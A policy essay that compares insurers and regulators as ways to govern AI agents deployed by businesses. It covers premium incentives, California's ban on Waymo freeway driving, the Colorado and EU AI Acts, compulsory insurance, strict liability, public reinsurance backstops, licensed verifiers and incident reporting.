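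Premiums can also allow for differences between businesses, whereas a regulator typically requires the same precaution from all of them. A condensed version of the argument, published by the Cato Institute, compares the premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. The refund retailer would pay $15,000 for human sign-off to save $25,200 in premiums. A retailer with the same risk but a $30,000 bill for sign-off would decline it, and rightly, since sign-off would prevent only $18,000 of losses.

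They report some direct evidence from workers' compensation, which US employers must buy to cover injuries at work. Insurers adjust each employer's premium based on its own past claims, and this seems to have made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Large employers have enough injuries for insurers to judge their risk from past claims. The refund retailer has one serious loss in 50 years, so an insurer could learn almost nothing about its risk from its record.

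Critics reply that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself causes. They argue that a discount should be judged against what the retailer would have done without insurance. If the retailer dropped sign-off only because it was insured, a discount that gets it to restore sign-off has, on this view, achieved nothing. This argument fits a retailer that can pay for its own mistakes and understands the odds.

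Insurers may also gain little from safer customers. Suppose sign-off is switched on just after the retailer has paid its $28,000 premium. The insurer saves $18,000 in expected claims that year. At renewal, competition pushes the premium down to $2,800, and the loading for the insurer's costs, capital and profit falls from $8,000 to $800. After three renewals, the insurer has lost $21,600 of loading, more than the $18,000 it saved. It would need ten customers with sign-off to collect the $8,000 of loading it once collected from one customer without it.

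In a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Trout answers that insurers want affordable premiums so that they can attract more customers. That is plausible for AI agents, because most potential customers have yet to buy coverage. In an established market, insurers may have the opposite incentive. Avraham and Porat argue that insurers might even act to maintain long-term risks, because their business depends on those risks.

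Insurers have less reason to fund research into safer agent settings because competitors can copy the results. Motor insurers solved this problem by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. AI insurers could do the same, but they would first have to agree to pay for it.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to settle the dispute by asking what would go wrong without insurance. One problem is that some firms cannot pay for the harm they cause. Such a firm could be safer with a policy priced on how it configures its AI agents than with no insurance, but it has little reason to buy one. This is the main argument for making cover compulsory.

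### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

Waymo builds and operates driverless taxis. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported by Fortune in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An insurer that looked only at crashes would have considered the company a low risk.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Six days after the construction incident, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways. The restriction applied to its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing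 (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)).

The DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective action (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then also suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt was the second to the company's freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

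Three harmless entries are weak evidence of safety. Even if each had a one-in-three chance of injuring someone, there would be about a 30% chance that none of them did. If the true chance was 1 in 100 and the average injury would have cost $3 million, each entry carried an expected loss of $30,000, even though none led to a claim.

An insurer with access to the cars' records could still have charged for these near misses, much as motor insurers charge for hard braking. Waymo could then have decided whether freeway driving was worth the extra premium. That would be reasonable if someone could estimate the danger fairly well, but the failure of the earlier fixes suggests nobody understood the fault well enough to price it. The cars also share software, so a mistake three of them make on one day could recur across the fleet.

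The case that California overreacted depends on how passengers travel instead. If the ban shifted 10 million freeway miles to human drivers who have one injury crash per million miles, and if Waymo's 82% lower injury-crash rate held on freeways, the ban would cause about eight extra injury crashes. Both assumptions are very uncertain. As with Tesla's software, an overall figure can hide a weakness on one kind of road.

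On balance, the DMV's willingness to act before anyone was hurt was a strength. It restricted the mode of driving that had gone wrong and left Waymo's city service running. A ban only near roadworks would have been narrower still, but it would have relied on the cars to recognise roadworks, which they had failed to do. The ban will become harder to defend if it continues long after Waymo can demonstrate a fix.

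The DMV could act within a week because Waymo needed a DMV permit. The public could also see the problem, and one driver filmed the encounter with the highway patrol. A retailer needs no permit to run a refund agent, and the public would not see the agent nearly pay a thousand fraudulent claims.

### What the law asks of deployers

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, applies to deployers as well as developers. Seampoint's *The AI Liability Squeeze* explains that the Act covers AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in making, important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Deployers must run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. Lawmakers delayed the Act's start date from February to June 30, 2026.

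Those rules would cover a hiring agent but probably not a refund agent. Yearly assessments also have the same weakness as early cyber insurance questionnaires.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with settings. A business that uses a system the Act classes as high-risk must assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most such systems. Ordinary refunds are not on the Act's high-risk list either.

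Both laws concentrate on decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, a sensible priority for a regulator with limited staff. This focus leaves insurers a large area where an agent can lose a lot of money and no one has a legal duty to supervise it.

US federal measures mostly concern the companies that build models. Third Way, a think tank, says that federal vetting of new models is voluntary and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, has a budget of only $15 million. The White House steers releases through executive orders and export controls instead.

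These powers can affect deployers abruptly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government made two of the most capable US models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A retailer whose agent ran on one of these models would have lost access to the model, however carefully the retailer had configured the agent. A regulator that can switch off a model can therefore cause a correlated loss as well as prevent one.

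### Insurers and regulators compared

| | Insurers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Claims, plus any data the customer agrees to share | Reports and inspections, backed by legal powers |
| Speed | At renewal, or sooner if the policy allows | Quick with existing powers, slow to gain new ones |
| Harm with no claimant | Little reason to count it | Can investigate it |
| Losses beyond a firm's means | Can pay, up to the policy limit | Can prohibit the activity beforehand |
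| Power to compel | Only over businesses that want cover | Over everyone the law covers |
| Accountability | To shareholders and customers | To courts, legislatures and voters |

Insurers' information advantage over regulators depends on having claims or telemetry to study. For AI agents, insurers have few claims and regulators have few reports, so neither is well informed yet. Regulators can demand records from every company that had a certain kind of failure, while an insurer sees only its own customers' records. But insurers can more easily hire people who can read an agent's logs.

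The DMV took six days to issue its order under a power it already had, whereas Colorado allowed more than two years between signing its law and the revised start date. An insurer can add a new question to next month's applications without asking a legislature. A bad question also causes less trouble than a bad law would, because a deployer that objects can look for another insurer.

Regulators have a clear advantage in dealing with harm that nobody claims for. If an agent wrongly refuses 20,000 refunds of $50 each, customers lose $1 million, but perhaps none of them sues. A regulator could require the retailer to recheck a random sample of refusals and repay the customers it had wronged. The FTC acted for GM's drivers in a similar way.

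Fines, like lawsuits, work badly on firms that can't pay them. A rule against unlimited payments by AI agents can work on such firms if someone enforces it before a loss.

Regulators answer to the public in ways that insurers don't. Someone who objects to a rule can challenge it in court or vote against the people who made it, while a small business that loses its coverage may get no explanation. State insurance departments do supervise policy wording, but they approved most of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Governments can act arbitrarily too, and Third Way calls the current federal approach "ad hoc governance".

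### Compulsory cover and wider liability

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. They argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. A requirement to buy insurance therefore does little unless the law also decides who must pay.

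In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes extending strict liability to the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. If courts or lawmakers also applied it to deployers, people harmed by an agent would no longer have to prove that the deployer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is in the deployer's own logs. More of the harm agents cause would then lead to claims, and insurers would include more of it in their premiums.

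Most recent proposals do not go that far. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would impose strict liability only on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it expressly excludes deployers. It covers catastrophes, such as property damage of at least $1 billion in one event or over 12 months. A faulty update that cost 100 retailers $1 million each would fall far below that threshold.

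Small deployers would pay for developers' liability only through the price of the model. If that liability raised the price by 1%, a shop that spends $3,000 a year on a model would pay another $30. In return, developers would have more reason to test their updates.

Compulsory insurance would cost deployers much more. The table shows the average yearly cost to the small firm with $200,000 in assets if its agent is as risky as the retailer's.

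| | Agent acts alone | A human signs off |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Compulsory cover, insurer sees the setting | $28,000 | $17,800 |
| Compulsory cover, insurer cannot see it and nobody else uses sign-off | $28,000 | $43,000 |

If the insurer can see whether sign-off is on, the firm turns it on. Its costs rise by $13,800 a year, and the expected harm falls by $18,000. If the insurer can't see the setting, the firm pays $24,000 more and the agent stays just as dangerous, although its victims are more likely to receive compensation.

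Compulsory insurance would lead some firms to stop using AI agents. That is desirable when an agent costs more in harm and precautions than it saves, but not when firms stop because of administrative costs. If a corner shop's agent has an expected loss of $500 but costs the insurer $2,000 to assess, the premium would be about $2,700, most of it for administration. Exempting agents that can pay out only small sums would address this problem better than exempting small firms, since a small firm can run a dangerous agent.

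Compulsory cover would stop reckless firms from avoiding insurance and would help victims of firms that can't pay. It would not help insurers observe what they are insuring, and it would increase correlated losses because more businesses using the same model would have a policy to claim on. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* lists correlated losses among the gaps that would remain, and discusses how insurance can change the behaviour of claimants, courts and legislatures as well as defendants. An insured firm is more worth suing than one with no money, so claims might rise even if agents became no worse.

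The Washington think tank FDD (2026) warned the US Treasury that requiring businesses to buy cyber insurance before fixing its supply would only raise prices. AI insurance is scarcer than cyber insurance, so a mandate in 2026 would have forced small deployers to buy from a few insurers with little experience.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance for developers because insurers would stake their own capital on their assessments. Insuring developers is easier to arrange than insuring deployers, as there are few frontier developers and each can afford a detailed inspection. But it would only indirectly discipline a retailer that deploys agents, for example if an insurer required the developer to refuse customers who let agents make unlimited payments.

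### Public money for the largest losses

No private insurer can promise to pay for a catastrophe larger than its capital. Trout (2024) therefore proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, with the government as insurer of last resort. Developers would have to join once a model's training passed a threshold of effective compute (roughly, the computing power used, adjusted for better methods). They would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and the programme would support risk modelling and safety research.

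Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which would be simple to measure. But if compute alone set the fee, two developers with the same effective compute would pay the same amount even if only one tested its updates thoroughly. Cyber insurers made a similar mistake when they based hospitals' premiums on revenue and ignored their security. The programme would cover losses too large for insurers, at little direct cost to small deployers, but it would improve safety only if careful developers paid less.

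Weil has suggested using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Suppose an accident that cost $1 million showed that a developer had taken a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $100 billion disaster. The court could add $10 million, the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. This would penalise near misses, as California's DMV did, but only after someone had suffered enough harm to sue. It would also require a judge or jury to estimate a probability that experts dispute.

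A public backstop could also support deployers' insurers. FDD wants Congress to authorise a reinsurance programme for cyber losses, in which the government would pay once the industry's total losses passed a set amount. Insurers would keep part of the loss, and the government would cap its liability and recover its money later. If a shared failure cost $30 billion and the government paid 80% of the losses above $10 billion, it would pay $16 billion. Recovering that over ten years from policies with $16 billion in yearly premiums would add 10% to prices, or $250 a year for a small business with a $2,500 policy.

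The proposal covers only risks that cyber policies already insure. If insurers excluded AI from those policies, the government would not back any AI losses. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a separate framework for AI, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear plants.

The strongest reason for arranging a backstop early comes from terrorism insurance. After the 9/11 attacks, insurers withdrew cover, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a similar withdrawal and a slowdown. A backstop would keep insurers in the market and still able to influence deployers. But if it were cheap and charged every insurer the same rate, insurers would have less reason to limit how many of their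 customers depended on one model.

### Licensed verifiers and incident reports

Allen proposes four interventions to build an AI insurance market, including a system of licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would set safety outcomes, and these private organisations would compete to check whether AI systems achieved them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, says companies would choose to take part in return for a trusted signal and greater legal clarity.

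AI Frontiers reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Connecticut enacted a law in spring 2026 that includes a pilot scheme letting the state approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

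*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, supports a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would require verification of the most powerful models. Verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

Licensed verifiers could partly solve the observation problem by giving insurers a check that no insurer has to fund alone. But in most of these schemes, the company would choose and pay its own verifier, which is the conflict of interest that Zeltser saw in AIUC-1. Verifying a model also does not show whether a retailer has limited how much its agent can pay. Checking every deployer would be expensive for small ones, unless the platforms they use could meet most of the requirements for them.

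Legal protection for certified companies could weaken insurance. If a certificate protected the retailer from liability for half the harm its refund agent causes, the retailer would stop requiring sign-off, as it did when half the victims could not claim. Connecticut's approach is safer in this respect because a certificate that only helps in court leaves the deployer with more to lose.

Incident reporting would be cheaper and help both insurers and regulators. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modeled on NASA's database of aviation reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reporting with the power to investigate, and says that voluntary reports from AI companies have "proven insufficient".

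Insurers hold useful records too. An AI Frontiers article on AI disasters suggests the US Treasury's power to demand data from insurers as a model. Trout and colleagues also suggest that supervisors direct insurers to end silent cover by a set date. That would let insurers start charging according to an agent's settings, but small deployers would lose protection they now get free, and some would not replace it.

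Incident reports would be most useful for pricing if they recorded both the damage and the configuration, including the model version, the agent's permissions and whether a human had approved the action. A small deployer might need a day to complete one, which is a modest burden if the duty applies only to severe incidents. The database should also accept reports of near misses. If a bank's limit stops a retailer's refund agent from paying out $1 million, the retailer has no loss to claim for, but other retailers using the same model would want to know.
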